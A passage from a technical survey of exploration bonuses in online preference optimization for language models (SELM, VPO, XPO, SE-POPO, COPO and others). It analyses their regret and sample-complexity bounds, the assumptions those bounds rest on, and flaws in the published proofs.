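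predicted chance that B beats A = w + α(p − 0.1)/N.

Without the bonus, the prediction would equal w, the observed share. The bonus can raise it by at most 0.9α/N and lower it by at most 0.1α/N. With α = 5, the prediction can exceed the observed share by up to 45 percentage points after 10 comparisons, 4.5 points after 100 and 0.45 points after 1,000.

The course of training with α = 5 and β = 0.1 would be roughly as follows:

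- **No comparison of A with B yet.** Every pair is a duplicate, so the DPO loss is the same for all policies. The bonus is unopposed and favours a policy that nearly always gives B.
- **A few comparisons.** As long as B has lost fewer than 0.9α = 4.5 times, the total loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. In effect, α sets how many losses the learner tolerates before it reconsiders.
- **After 100 comparisons, 27 of them won by B.** The predicted win rate is between 26.5 and 27 percent, and the policy almost never gives B.
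- **After 100 comparisons, 73 of them won by B.** The predicted win rate is between 73 and 77.5 percent, and the policy gives B more than 99.9 percent of the time.

The bonus mainly helps by getting the two answers compared at all. By the hundredth comparison, it has almost no influence on which answer the policy prefers.

In VPO, the labels gain weight relative to the bonus as data accumulates, because the DPO loss is a sum over all pairs while the bonus is a single average. XPO adds another bonus term in each round, so the balance between the DPO loss and the bonus stays about the same throughout a run. Its theoretical analysis instead uses a smaller bonus weight α for longer runs, proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

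The drawback of optimism is that the learner uses some early samples on bad responses. Mei and colleagues saw this in a simulation with ten possible responses and random rewards, averaged over 50 runs. They measured regret, the total shortfall against the best policy. With a suitable α, VPO had slightly more regret than ordinary reward fitting over the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. In a summarization experiment with a language model, VPO's win rate also fluctuated more during training than online DPO's, particularly with the larger of two values of α. Mei and colleagues suspect that the more varied data delayed learning.

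With real text, α has to be small because the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens. If each token contributes about −1, a 300-token answer has a log-probability of about −300. In SELM, which absorbs β into α and averages the DPO loss over pairs, Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.001 for one model and 0.0001 for another. At 0.001, the bonus term for such an answer is about −0.3, comparable in size to the DPO loss of 0.69 on a pair the policy cannot yet rank. They chose α by trying four values and comparing average reward scores on held-out prompts. For the first model, α = 0.0001 gave about the same results as iterative DPO, while large values made the policy too optimistic to be very effective. No theory supplies the right value in advance, because the formulas for α contain quantities that nobody can measure for a language model.

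### How the three methods differ

The three bonuses have nearly the same formula, but the methods apply it to different responses.

| | SELM | VPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses compared | One new response, ranked together with two from an existing dataset | Two from the current policy | One from the current policy, one from the reference model |
| Responses made less probable by the bonus | The new responses | Responses from π_cal; rejected responses in the language-model experiments | The reference model's responses |
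| Reference model | Replaced by the latest policy after each round | Fixed | Fixed |
| Main addition | Cancels the offset by subtracting the reward of reference responses | Calibration condition; a version for fixed data | Fixed source for the second response; token-by-token analysis |

For SELM's experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, among the training rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote one new response per prompt. A small reward model, PairRM, ranked it together with the dataset's preferred and rejected responses, and training used the best and worst of the three. The dataset responses did not come from the policy, so they added variety that plain online DPO lacks. The iterative DPO baseline used the same procedure, so this variety does not explain any difference between it and SELM. Zhang and colleagues also give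 a theoretical version of SELM that samples one response from the latest policy and one from the reference model, much as XPO does.

SELM replaces the reference model after each round, so its bonus discourages the responses the policy was producing at the end of the previous round, whereas XPO's bonus discourages those the starting model produced. Suppose a policy stops giving the starting model's usual answer and settles on a mediocre alternative. XPO's bonus will keep penalizing the old answer and put little pressure on the new one, while SELM's bonus will target the new one. However, SELM begins each round with the policy equal to its reference model, where the bonus's pushes on the policy cancel on average.

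VPO's experiments depart furthest from the derivation. The calibration policy is supposed to be fixed and independent of the algorithm, but in the experiments with online feedback, Mei and colleagues used the rejected responses generated so far, which change as training proceeds. The bonus then lowers the probability of familiar responses that lose their comparisons, but not of those that win. DPO already lowers the probability of rejected responses relative to preferred ones, so part of any benefit could come from strengthening that effect rather than from exploration.

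VPO also draws both responses from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warn against. VPO's regret guarantee still holds, but it includes a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β.

Xie and colleagues also simplified XPO for their own experiment. They ran three large rounds instead of many small ones and describe drawing the pairs in each round from the current policy. They kept the reference model fixed. Their baseline was the same procedure with α = 0, so the comparison isolates the effect of the bonus but doesn't test the change in sampling.

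### Why fixed data call for the opposite sign

With a fixed dataset, no later label can correct a mistaken bet on an untested response, so VPO reverses the sign of the bonus. The learner minimizes ℓ(r) + α·J*(r), which favours reward functions that promise little. The same derivation as before gives

Σ (DPO loss on each pair) − αβ·E[log π(y|x)] for y drawn from π_cal.

Training now raises the probability of familiar responses. If π_cal is the reference model, the new term pulls the policy back towards it.

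Mei and colleagues show that this matches the standard meaning of pessimism. The resulting policy does best in a game against an opponent who picks the reward function. The opponent tries to make the policy score badly but is penalized for contradicting the labels. It can assign a low reward without penalty to a response that appears in no comparison, but would incur a large penalty for doing so to a response that has won hundreds of them.

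In the two-answer example, plain DPO responds only to B's share of wins, while VPO also takes account of the number of comparisons. With β = 0.1 and α = 5, if B won 7 of 10 comparisons in a fixed dataset, a model trained with plain DPO would produce B 99.8 percent of the time, although 7 wins in 10 could easily be luck. Pessimistic VPO would lower this to 41 percent. If B had won 70 of 100, plain DPO would still give 99.8 percent, and pessimistic VPO would give 98.6 percent. Optimistic VPO adjusts for the number of comparisons in the opposite direction, so after 7 wins in 10 it would move B's probability as close to 100 percent as training allowed.

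If π_cal is instead the set of preferred responses in the dataset, the pessimistic term becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those responses. Developers were already combining this fine-tuning with DPO, partly because DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses. Xie and colleagues mention concurrent work by Liu and others that also flips the sign of the bonus to make offline training pessimistic.

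Mei and colleagues tested pessimistic VPO on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They paired the correct answer to each of 1,119 training questions with its wrong answers, which gave 3,357 comparisons, and trained three models for 3,000 steps. DPO's accuracy declined as training continued, while VPO's held steady, as would be expected if pessimism prevents a policy from exploiting errors in the fitted rewards. But the calibration responses in this test were the correct answers themselves, so the extra term also trained the models directly to give correct answers. We therefore can't tell how much of VPO's advantage came from this direct training and how much from caution about untested responses.

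## What do the sample-efficiency guarantees promise, and on what conditions?

The number of comparisons online DPO needs can grow exponentially as β shrinks, because in the worst case the reference model almost never gives the better response. XPO's guarantee removes this dependence, so the best response being rare under the reference model does not by itself raise the number of comparisons required. That number still grows exponentially with the reward range, and the proof relies on conditions that real training only partly meets. Several later methods try to remove the exponential dependence on the reward range, with mixed success.

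### The XPO theorem

Xie and colleagues measure how far the policy π̂ that XPO returns falls short of the best policy π* on the penalized objective J. They prove that after T rounds, each with one labelled comparison, and with a suitable bonus weight α,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ (V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·√(C_cov·log(|Π|T/δ)·log²(T)/T)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The sign ≲ hides a constant factor. The other quantities are as follows:

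- R_max is the reward range, the largest possible difference in reward between two responses.
- V_max is a similar limit on implicit rewards. For every policy in the class and every response, β·|log(π/π_ref)| must be at most V_max.
- Π is the class of policies that training can choose from, and |Π| is the number of policies in it.
- C_cov is the coverability of the class.

The error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many. Up to logarithmic factors in T and δ, reaching an error of ε takes

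T ≈ (V_max + R_max)²·e^(4R_max)·C_cov·log|Π|/ε²

comparisons. This formula contains no exponential in 1/β. Xie and colleagues point out that β can therefore shrink as T grows, which turns the result into a guarantee about the reward itself, without the penalty.

### Coverability and coverage by the reference model

Coverage by the reference model is the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all responses and all policies in the class. If it is a million, some policy gives a response a million times as often as the reference model does, and passive sampling may need a million tries to find that response. Coverability replaces π_ref with whichever distribution μ makes the largest ratio as small as possible:

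C_cov = min over μ of { max over π and y of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) }.

For a single prompt, the best μ gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy in the class gives it. C_cov is then the sum of those highest probabilities.

In the two-response example from Xie and colleagues' lower bound, the class contains only the reference model, which nearly always answers *b*, and a policy that nearly always answers *a*. The highest probability either policy assigns to each response is just under 1, and these sum to a C_cov of just under 2 for any β in the proposition's range. Coverage by the reference model is about 268,000 at β = 0.01. A μ that gives *a* and *b* probability 1/2 each would cover both policies well. XPO doesn't need to find this μ, which appears only in the proof.

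Coverability is small when a class contains few policies or when its policies overlap. If 1,000 policies each always give a different response, C_cov is 1,000, and a learner may have to try most of them. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, the class of all possible policies over 300-token texts has a coverability of 50,000³⁰⁰. The figure for a real language model should be far lower, because the same weights determine all its responses. But nobody can compute it, since it involves a sum over all possible texts. The theorem proves that exploration needs few labels when coverability is small, but it doesn't show whether coverability is small for language models.

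### The proof in three steps

The proof starts by splitting the shortfall of a policy π into two parts. It uses the same fact as the derivation of the bonus, that r(x, y) − β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is equal for all responses to a prompt. It follows that

J(π*) − J(π) = β·E[log π(ỹ|x) − log π*(ỹ|x)] + E[ĝ(y, ỹ) − g(y, ỹ)],

where y comes from π and ỹ from the reference model, g is the true reward gap between them, and ĝ is the gap in π's implicit rewards. The first part is negative if π gives the reference model's responses lower log-probabilities than π* does, on average. XPO's bonus pushes in that direction. The second part is the amount by which π overrates its own responses relative to the reference model's.

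The next step is a potential argument, which limits how often the policy can overrate new responses. Training makes ĝ accurate on earlier comparisons, but the second part concerns responses from the current policy, which may be new. Whenever the policy overrates a new response, the resulting comparisons join the data, and later policies have to fit them. Since one distribution μ covers every policy in the class to within a factor of C_cov, policies can't keep moving to responses that every earlier policy rarely produced. The proof turns this into a bound with two terms, one proportional to α·C_cov and the other proportional to the squared error on past comparisons divided by α.

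Finally, a concentration argument links that squared error to the loss XPO minimizes. With enough data, the average loss is close to its expected value for all policies at once, and the remaining error grows only with log|Π|. The best policy is in the class and predicts every reward gap exactly, so a policy that minimizes the loss must predict past gaps fairly well. The factor e^(2R_max) comes from converting errors in win rates, which can be estimated from the labels, into errors in reward gaps. Choosing α proportional to 1/√T balances the two terms and gives the square root in the theorem.

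### How a real training run compares with the assumptions

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for three rounds, using sets of 20,000 prompts. Their experiment departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways.

The class must contain π*, so some setting of the network's weights must multiply the reference model's probability for every text by exactly the right factor. The theorem doesn't cover a network that only approximates π*. A class large enough to make this assumption plausible also has a large log|Π|. If each of 8 billion weights takes 16 bits, log|Π| is about 9 × 10¹⁰, while the run used about 60,000 comparisons. Even with every other factor set to 1, the bound on the error would exceed 1,000. This count is crude, and the effective number of distinct policies may be far smaller, but the theorem can't give a meaningful error estimate for this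 run.

Running only a few rounds is also a problem. Xie and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds with fewer rounds and a larger batch in each. Larger batches reduce the noise in the labels, but training can correct an optimistic guess about new responses only after the policy has produced them. In a three-round run, the first batch comes from the reference model, the next two test the policies from the first two updates, and no batch tests the policy from the third update.

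The limit on density ratios holds for any particular set of networks if V_max is large enough. For example, if a trained policy doubles the probability of each token in a 300-token answer, the log-ratio for the whole answer is 208, which at β = 0.1 requires a V_max of at least 20.8. The theorem's error grows only linearly with V_max, so its size matters less than the reward range. Xie and colleagues note that developers can measure and control V_max in practice.

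The labels must also follow the Bradley–Terry model, which, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out, rules out cyclic preferences. Xie and colleagues used a language model as the rater and had it compare two responses directly, so its choices may not fit a single scale. If a rater always picks the response it considers better, even by a tiny margin, its labels contain no noise, and the Bradley–Terry model can represent them only with infinite reward gaps. An automated rater used this way can therefore undermine a guarantee that depends on R_max.

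Finally, the theorem assumes that every round finds the exact minimum of a non-convex loss. Xie and colleagues note that, for a simple class of policies, the loss becomes convex when β is at least about as large as R_max. But with such a large β, the best policy stays close to the reference model, so there is little need to explore.

### Why the reward range matters so much

The factor e^(4R_max) in the number of comparisons is about 55 at a reward range of 1, 8.9 million at 4, and 2 × 10¹⁷ at 10. A range of 4 is not extreme, because it means that the best response beats the worst 98 percent of the time, and a competent rater should pick the correct answer more often than that when a question has only one.

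The objective depends on rewards, but raters supply win rates, so the learner has to invert the logistic function to infer a reward gap Δ. Because that function is almost flat at large gaps, a small error in the win rate becomes an error in the gap roughly 1/σ′(Δ) times as large, where σ′ is the function's slope.

| Reward gap | Better response wins | Error in gap relative to error in win rate |
|---|---|---|
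| 1 | 73.1% | 5 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 57 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2,983 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 |

The choice of opponent can therefore determine whether two good answers can be told apart. Suppose the second response to the Moon prompt is always "Because it moves." The paragraph about sunlight has a reward 8 higher and wins 99.966 percent of its comparisons, while the lamp-and-ball answer has a reward 9 higher and wins 99.988 percent. Separating these rates by two standard errors would take about 41,000 comparisons for each answer. If the opponent were instead another paragraph as good as the one about sunlight, the rates would be 50 and 73 percent, and 34 comparisons for each answer would be enough.

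Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the exp(R_max) factor reflects a weakness of methods that always draw the second response from the reference model, such as XPO, rather than loose analysis. Comparing against a fixed model helps correct mistaken guesses early in training, but as the policy improves, its responses win nearly every comparison and the labels no longer distinguish good responses from better ones. Xie and colleagues had described the exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, and every earlier guarantee for this setting contained it.

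### SE-POPO's stronger opponents

SE-POPO, the algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose, replaces the opponent with a stronger one at intervals. In its theoretical form it works as follows:

1. Make the reference model the first sampler.
2. Run an inner algorithm, POPO, for T rounds. In each round, draw one response from the current policy and one from the sampler, have the rater choose, and update the policy using the DPO loss and a bonus.
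3. Make the result of that run, a random mixture of its policies, the new sampler.
4. Repeat until there have been about R_max intervals, and return the last result.

The bonus is the policy's own predicted chance of beating the sampler:

E[σ(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)))],

with y from the policy and y′ from the sampler. XPO's optimism favours higher rewards without limit, whereas a probability can't exceed 1. Once the predicted win rate is close to 100 percent, POPO gains almost nothing from assuming that a response is better still.

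The matching measure of performance is preference-based regret, which adds up, over all rounds,

P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′),

where y* is the best policy's response. For POPO, this regret is at most of order √(dT·log(T/d)·log(|ℛ|/δ)) + βT·C_KL. Here d is the number of features that describe a comparison, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C_KL is the divergence KL(π*‖π_ref), with π* now the best policy for reward alone. The bound contains no exponential in R_max, because the learner never has to convert win rates into rewards.

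Users care about rewards, however, so Chen and colleagues also prove a lemma that makes the conversion when the opponent is good enough. If y is at most 1 better than the opponent y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20·R_max·[P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

POPO must still find a strong opponent, and it uses the intervals to do so. Suppose the best response is 8 better than the sampler's, so it wins 99.97 percent of comparisons with the sampler. A policy within 20 percentage points of this win rate wins at least about 80 percent, so its responses must be at least about 1.4 better than the sampler's. POPO can reach this level from a modest number of comparisons, without knowing exactly how good the best response is. The improved policy then becomes the next opponent. After about R_max intervals, the sampler is within 1 of the best response on most prompts, and the lemma applies.

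The full algorithm needs on the order of d·R_max⁷·log(|ℛ|/δ)/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Each interval contributes a factor of R_max⁶, and the number of intervals contributes another factor of R_max. Doubling the reward range from 4 to 8 multiplies this bound by 128, whereas it multiplies e^(4R_max) by nearly 9 million.

The improvement depends on demanding conditions. One version of the bound requires every candidate preference model to be linear in d features of the prompt and the two responses, even though the Bradley–Terry model applies a logistic function to the reward gap. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other preference models by replacing d with a more general measure of complexity. In both versions, the bound is polynomial in R_max only if d or its replacement does not grow exponentially with the reward range.

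The penalty weight must also be very small. The theorem requires β to fall faster than 1/√T, which is about 0.007 for an interval of 20,000 comparisons, but the experiments used β = 0.1. The difference matters because of the term β·T·C_KL. Suppose the best policy always gives one particular 300-token answer, and the reference model gives each of its tokens a log-probability of about −1. C_KL is then about 300, and the proof's penalty term, β·C_KL/4, comes to 7.5 per comparison at β = 0.1. Since regret per comparison can't exceed 1, the bound is empty at this setting. (The published theorem also appears to invert its formula for α. The proof gives the stated bound if α grows with √T, as in VPO, instead of shrinking with it.)

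Chen and colleagues tested code that is much simpler than the theoretical algorithm. It runs for three rounds, draws both responses from the latest policy, and resets the reference model after each round. It also drops the policy's own response from the bonus, because sampling new responses during each update was too slow. Chen and colleagues prove that this last change does little harm when β is small. The bonus weight fell from 0.1 to 0.05 and then to 0, so the final round was ordinary DPO. Any gains in the experiments are therefore weak evidence for the interval scheme that produces the polynomial bound.

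*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) supports the view that sampling is the weak point. It proves lower bounds showing that existing optimistic methods can explore inefficiently, and proposes an algorithm that targets uncertainty about the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. With a fixed set of responses and no prompts, the algorithm's regret bound grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and polynomially in the reward range and the number of responses. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 0.52, close to the usual 0.5. But the bound is of little use for text, because the number of possible responses is extremely large.

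### Bounds that hide the exponential in a constant

Other guarantees have a simpler form, bounding regret by a constant times √T, but each constant can be exponential in the reward range.

In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Cen, Mei and colleagues analyse VPO for rewards that are linear in d known features. If the features have length at most 1 and the weights at most C, rewards lie between −C and C. VPO's regret is then at most of order

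exp(2C + C/β)·√(κdT),

where κ is the largest ratio between the calibration policy's probabilities and the reference model's. With π_cal = π_ref, κ is 1. But even with C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is about 163,000, so bringing the average regret below 1 would take roughly 26 billion comparisons for each feature.

The dependence on β is consistent with VPO's choice of sampler. A policy that is optimal for rewards between −C and C can give a familiar response up to exp(2C/β) times less often than the reference model does. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, so its data may contain very few of the familiar responses it calibrates the reward against. For ordinary sampling, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) later improved the dependence on T to logarithmic, but the second paper's bound still contains a factor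 of e^(2/β).

DEPO, the method in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a bonus for comparisons unlike those already in the data. Zhang and colleagues bound its preference-based regret by a quantity of order

√T·log(|ℛ|/δ) + e^(O(S))·d·√T,

up to logarithmic factors. Here S limits the length of the reward weights and therefore the size of any reward gap, so it plays the role of R_max. The exponential returns because the bonus uses a confidence interval for the reward gap, whose width is proportional to 1/σ′(S). That factor is 57 at S = 4 and 2,983 at S = 8. DEPO assumes linear rewards, which suit the Bradley–Terry model better than SE-POPO's linear preferences, but loses the polynomial dependence on the reward range.

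Zhang and colleagues also give a version of the bound for diverse comparisons, which is no better than the original apart from logarithmic factors, although they present it as tighter. It assumes that in every round, the features of the sampled pairs vary by at least γ in each direction, and it replaces d·√T with √d·(√(T/γ) + 1/γ²). Because the feature vectors have length at most 1, γ can't exceed 1/d. The leading term, √(dT/γ), equals d·√T when γ = 1/d and is larger when γ is smaller.

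In *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, Jia (2026) proposes PbPO, which separates exploring from choosing a policy. To explore, each episode pairs the previous main policy with an "enhancer" that, as in Xiong and colleagues' scheme, makes the comparison as uncertain as possible. PbPO then chooses the new main policy that does best against its predecessor under the least favourable reward function still compatible with the labels. For linear rewards on whole responses, the regret over K episodes is at most of order M·d·√K, where M is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the possible reward gaps. The number of comparisons needed is of order M²d²/ε².

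Jia also proves that no algorithm can do better than order d·√K, and describes PbPO as nearly optimal, which is true if M is treated as a constant. But for reward gaps of up to 8, M² is about 8.9 million. With a separate reward for each token, the upper bound becomes M·d·H^(3/2)·√K for responses of H tokens, and the lower bound becomes d·H·√K. The upper bound is then larger by a factor of M·√H, and M can grow exponentially with H because the reward gap between two long responses is a sum over all their tokens. Jia notes that PbPO's optimization problem is generally intractable for neural networks, so the practical version uses an approximation that the theorems do not cover.

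### What exploration costs in computation

All these bounds are on the number of labels. A method could use few labels and still need an impractical amount of computation to decide which responses to submit for labelling. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the rewards an algorithm requests separately from the samples it draws from the language model. In their framework, the algorithm can learn about the model only by drawing these samples. Training a policy adjusts d weights on fixed features, roughly like training only the last layer of a network.

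They find that good coverage is unnecessary for using few labels but necessary for using little computation. The relevant quantity is the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which concerns the best policy alone and is written C_ref here. Their Theorem 2.1 takes rewards with a range of 1 and a single prompt. Any algorithm that works on all problems of this kind must either request rewards for a number of responses equal to at least an eighth of all possible responses, or draw a number of samples of order

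min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C_ref }.

The proof uses a problem with one excellent response that the algorithm must find. The reference model is unlikely to produce it, and so is any other policy that isn't already close to the best one. The algorithm can either search blindly through the possible weights, which takes time exponential in d, or sample from the reference model until the response appears, which takes about C_ref tries. An exploration bonus cannot help, because nothing the algorithm has seen indicates where to look.

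How severe this is depends on β. With enough features and equally poor coverage in both cases, the limit is about 148 samples at β = 0.1, which is trivial, and about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.01. The XPO theorem is consistent with this result because it bounds the number of labels and assumes the loss is minimized exactly.

When coverage is reasonable, Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm called SpannerSampling can need few reward labels and little computation. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference model, but keeps a pair and requests rewards for it only if the two responses' features differ in a direction that the pairs already kept do not cover. The number of pairs kept has a fixed limit, however many the algorithm draws. It then repeatedly estimates the reward function and samples responses in proportion to π_ref·exp(estimated reward/β), ignoring the estimates for responses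 on which it has too little data. To sample, it draws candidates from the reference model and accepts each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward.

The algorithm requests on the order of R_max²·d²/(β·min{ε, β}) rewards and draws a number of samples proportional to C_ref. Foster and colleagues state the result for numerical rewards, which avoid the problem of inverting win rates, and say that it extends readily to preferences. Even after training, generating each answer from the final policy takes on the order of C_ref samples, which might be acceptable if C_ref is 100 but not if it is a million.

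SpannerSampling works partly because it doesn't have to express its sampling rule as a single set of model weights. XPO and similar methods have that restriction because they explore only with policies from the class they are training. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm restricted in this way can be efficient in labels and also run in polynomial time on every problem, even if its running time is allowed to grow polynomially with C_ref and e^(R_max/β). A better optimizer therefore can't always overcome the non-convexity of XPO's loss. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that gradient descent fails on ordinary prompts.

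Exploring one step at a time can reduce the number of tries needed. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the reference model gets each right half the time, given correct earlier steps. It produces the whole proof about once in a million tries, but a learner that could recognize progress after each step would need only a few tries per step. Foster and colleagues prove a version of this in which the guarantee depends on coverage of single tokens rather than whole responses. Their result also assumes that the best policy has the same simple form at every token.

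The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Regret is a total over all rounds, so dividing it by the number of rounds gives the average shortfall.

| Method | Setting | Bound | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | General policy class; second response from the reference model | Error: (V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·√(C_cov·log(number of policies)/T) | The class contains the best policy, and each round finds the exact minimum |
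| SE-POPO | Bradley–Terry labels; about R_max successive samplers | Comparisons: d·R_max⁷·log(number of reward functions)/ε² | Preferences are linear in d features, and β is below 1/√T |
| VPO | Both responses from the current policy | Regret: e^(2C + C/β)·√(κdT) | Rewards are linear in d features |
| DEPO | Preference-based regret; sampler refreshed at intervals | Regret: √T·log(number of reward functions) + e^(O(S))·d·√T | Rewards are linear, with finitely many candidate functions |
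| PbPO | One reward per response; enhancer paired with previous policy | Regret: M·d·√K, with M exponential in the reward range | Rewards are linear, and each episode solves a min-max problem exactly |
| Targeting relevant reward differences | Fixed set of responses, no prompts | Regret: T^((β+1)/(β+2)), times a polynomial in the other parameters | The number of responses is manageable |
| SpannerSampling | Numerical rewards; candidates from the reference model | Rewards requested: R_max²·d²/(β·min{ε, β}); samples drawn: proportional to C_ref | Policies have d adjustable weights on fixed features, and the reference model covers the best policy |

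## Do the bonuses lead the model to rarely tried responses?

The exploration bonuses in SELM, VPO and XPO are useful only if they move the policy towards responses it has rarely tried. Li and colleagues argue that the bonuses, as formulated in theory, do not do this. They prove that under the usual KL penalty the bonus does not change which policies are optimal, and that under several other penalties it favours responses the reference model already gives often. Their proof for the KL penalty is correct for the formula they analyse, but all three methods use a different formula in practice.

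### A bonus that cancels out

The criticism concerns J*(r), the highest score that any policy can reach under a reward function r. Li and colleagues compare ordinary reward fitting with fitting that also favours a high J*(r), and conclude in their Lemma 3.1 that both lead to the same set of policies. The proof has three steps:

1. Put the best policy for r into the objective. This gives J*(r) = E[β log Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)], where the sum runs over all responses and the average over prompts.
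2. Replace r(x, y) with the implicit reward β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), as DPO does. The exponential becomes π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).
3. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves the sum of π(y|x) over all responses. That sum is 1, and its logarithm is 0.

The bonus is therefore zero for every policy, and only the DPO loss affects training.

However, step 2 drops the offset c(x), the part of the reward that is the same for every response to a prompt. Mei and colleagues introduced VPO's calibration condition to fix this offset by requiring familiar responses to have an average reward of zero. SELM subtracts the reference responses' average reward for the same reason. With either correction, the bonus varies with the policy instead of always being zero, so the lemma does not apply.

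Li and colleagues reply in an appendix that VPO's calibration distribution is an idealization that developers can't access, and that the rejected responses VPO uses instead do not have an average reward of zero. Developers can use any fixed source of responses, including the reference model, because the condition restricts the reward function and not the distribution, so access is not really a problem. The second objection is fair, since VPO's derivation does not cover rejected responses. Mei and colleagues leave the choice of calibration policy to future work.

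### The optimism condition and other penalties

Li and colleagues also propose a test of whether a bonus is optimistic, which avoids estimating uncertainty directly:

∂/∂π_s(y|x) [∂(bonus)/∂π(y|x)] < 0.

The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes up a response's probability. A bonus passes if this push is weaker for responses with a higher π_s, the probability that the learner has sampled the response over all the rounds so far. Nobody can compute π_s for a whole training run, so Li and colleagues substitute the reference model's probability.

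They apply the test to training with penalties other than the usual KL divergence, such as the forward KL divergence KL(π_ref‖π) and the Hellinger distance. The table gives the values of several bonuses for four policies in the Moon example, where A is the paragraph about sunlight and B is the lamp-and-ball answer. All averages are over the reference model's responses, and constant factors are left out.

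| Bonus | A 0.99 / B 0.01 | A 0.9 / B 0.1 (reference) | A 0.5 / B 0.5 | A 0.1 / B 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL, no offset: 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward KL, no offset: E[log(π/π_ref)] | −0.14 | 0 | −0.37 | −1.76 |
| Hellinger, no offset: E[√(π/π_ref)] | 0.98 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| SELM and XPO: −E[log π] | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Li and colleagues: −E[π] | −0.89 | −0.82 | −0.50 | −0.18 |

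The forward KL and Hellinger bonuses are highest when the policy equals the reference model, so they discourage exploration. If VPO uses the reference model as its calibration policy, the forward KL bonus is the same term that VPO adds for caution when the data are fixed.

These failures also depend on the missing offset. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, note that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged under a wide class of penalties, so the offset is arbitrary under those penalties, as it is under KL. Suppose a developer sets the offset so that the reference model's responses have an average reward of zero. The reference model incurs no penalty, so it scores zero, and the best policy scores higher unless it is identical to the reference model. A calibrated bonus therefore rewards moving away from the reference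 model under any of these penalties, although it may still reward a policy for making B even rarer. Li and colleagues' claim that the earlier methods' corrections can't extend beyond the KL penalty is too strong.

Their most general theorem also contains an error. They conclude that the uncorrected bonus draws the policy to the reference model under Pearson's χ² divergence, among others. In the proof, they find a point where the slope is zero but don't check whether it is a maximum, and for χ² it is a minimum.

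### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues accept that the bonuses in SELM, XPO and VPO have been effective as implemented, and include all three as special cases of their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) framework. This is consistent with their experiments, in which a baseline with the uncorrected formula had exactly the same results as DPO under the KL penalty, as the lemma predicts, while SELM, XPO and VPO had different results.

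GEB modifies the reward inside J* so that it also depends on the reference model's probabilities. After simplification, the bonus is

β·E[u·f′(u) − f(u)],

averaged over the reference model's responses. The function f defines the penalty, and the designer chooses u. If u depends only on π(y|x), the bonus passes the optimism condition as long as u falls whenever π(y|x) rises and stays above a set minimum. With the KL penalty, f(u) = u log u and the expression in brackets simplifies to u. Choosing u = 1 − log π(y|x) gives the bonus in SELM and XPO, and choosing u = 2 − π(y|x) gives −E[π(y|x)], once constants are dropped.

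With this second choice of u, the push on each response is −π_ref(y|x), which is −0.9 for A and −0.1 for B. Both pushes are downward, but A's is stronger and the probabilities must add up to one, so B gains what A loses. The values in the last row of the table rise steadily as B becomes more common, whereas the logarithmic bonus in the row above also rises when B becomes rarer.

This advantage is harder to get with real text. A 300-token answer with a log-probability of −300 has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, so −π(y|x) would have no measurable effect on training even at a weight of 50, the largest Li and colleagues report. A working version presumably uses a rescaled probability, such as an average per token.

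In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses. Applying it to preferred responses would lower their probability too, which would work against the DPO loss. The restriction improved win rates in all nine of their comparisons, by 0.07 to 2.6 percentage points. They also argue that it preserves optimism because rejected responses lie in low-probability regions, but this argument is unconvincing. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so the rejected one need not be the rarer one. Even if it were, the bonus would make it rarer still, because it lowers the probability of any response it applies to.

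The optimism condition also counts a response as unexplored whenever the reference model rarely produces it, even if raters have already compared it many times. Two other methods instead measure novelty against the data collected so far.

### Counting earlier responses

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, propose a method called COPO. It adds to the DPO objective the term

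α·E[1/√(N(x, y) + λ)],

where y comes from the current policy, N(x, y) is the number of times the response has appeared before, and λ is a small constant. With λ = 1, a response that has appeared 99 times earns 0.1 and a new one earns 1. The policy can therefore increase its bonus by shifting probability from familiar responses to new ones, and the incentive fades as the new ones accumulate.

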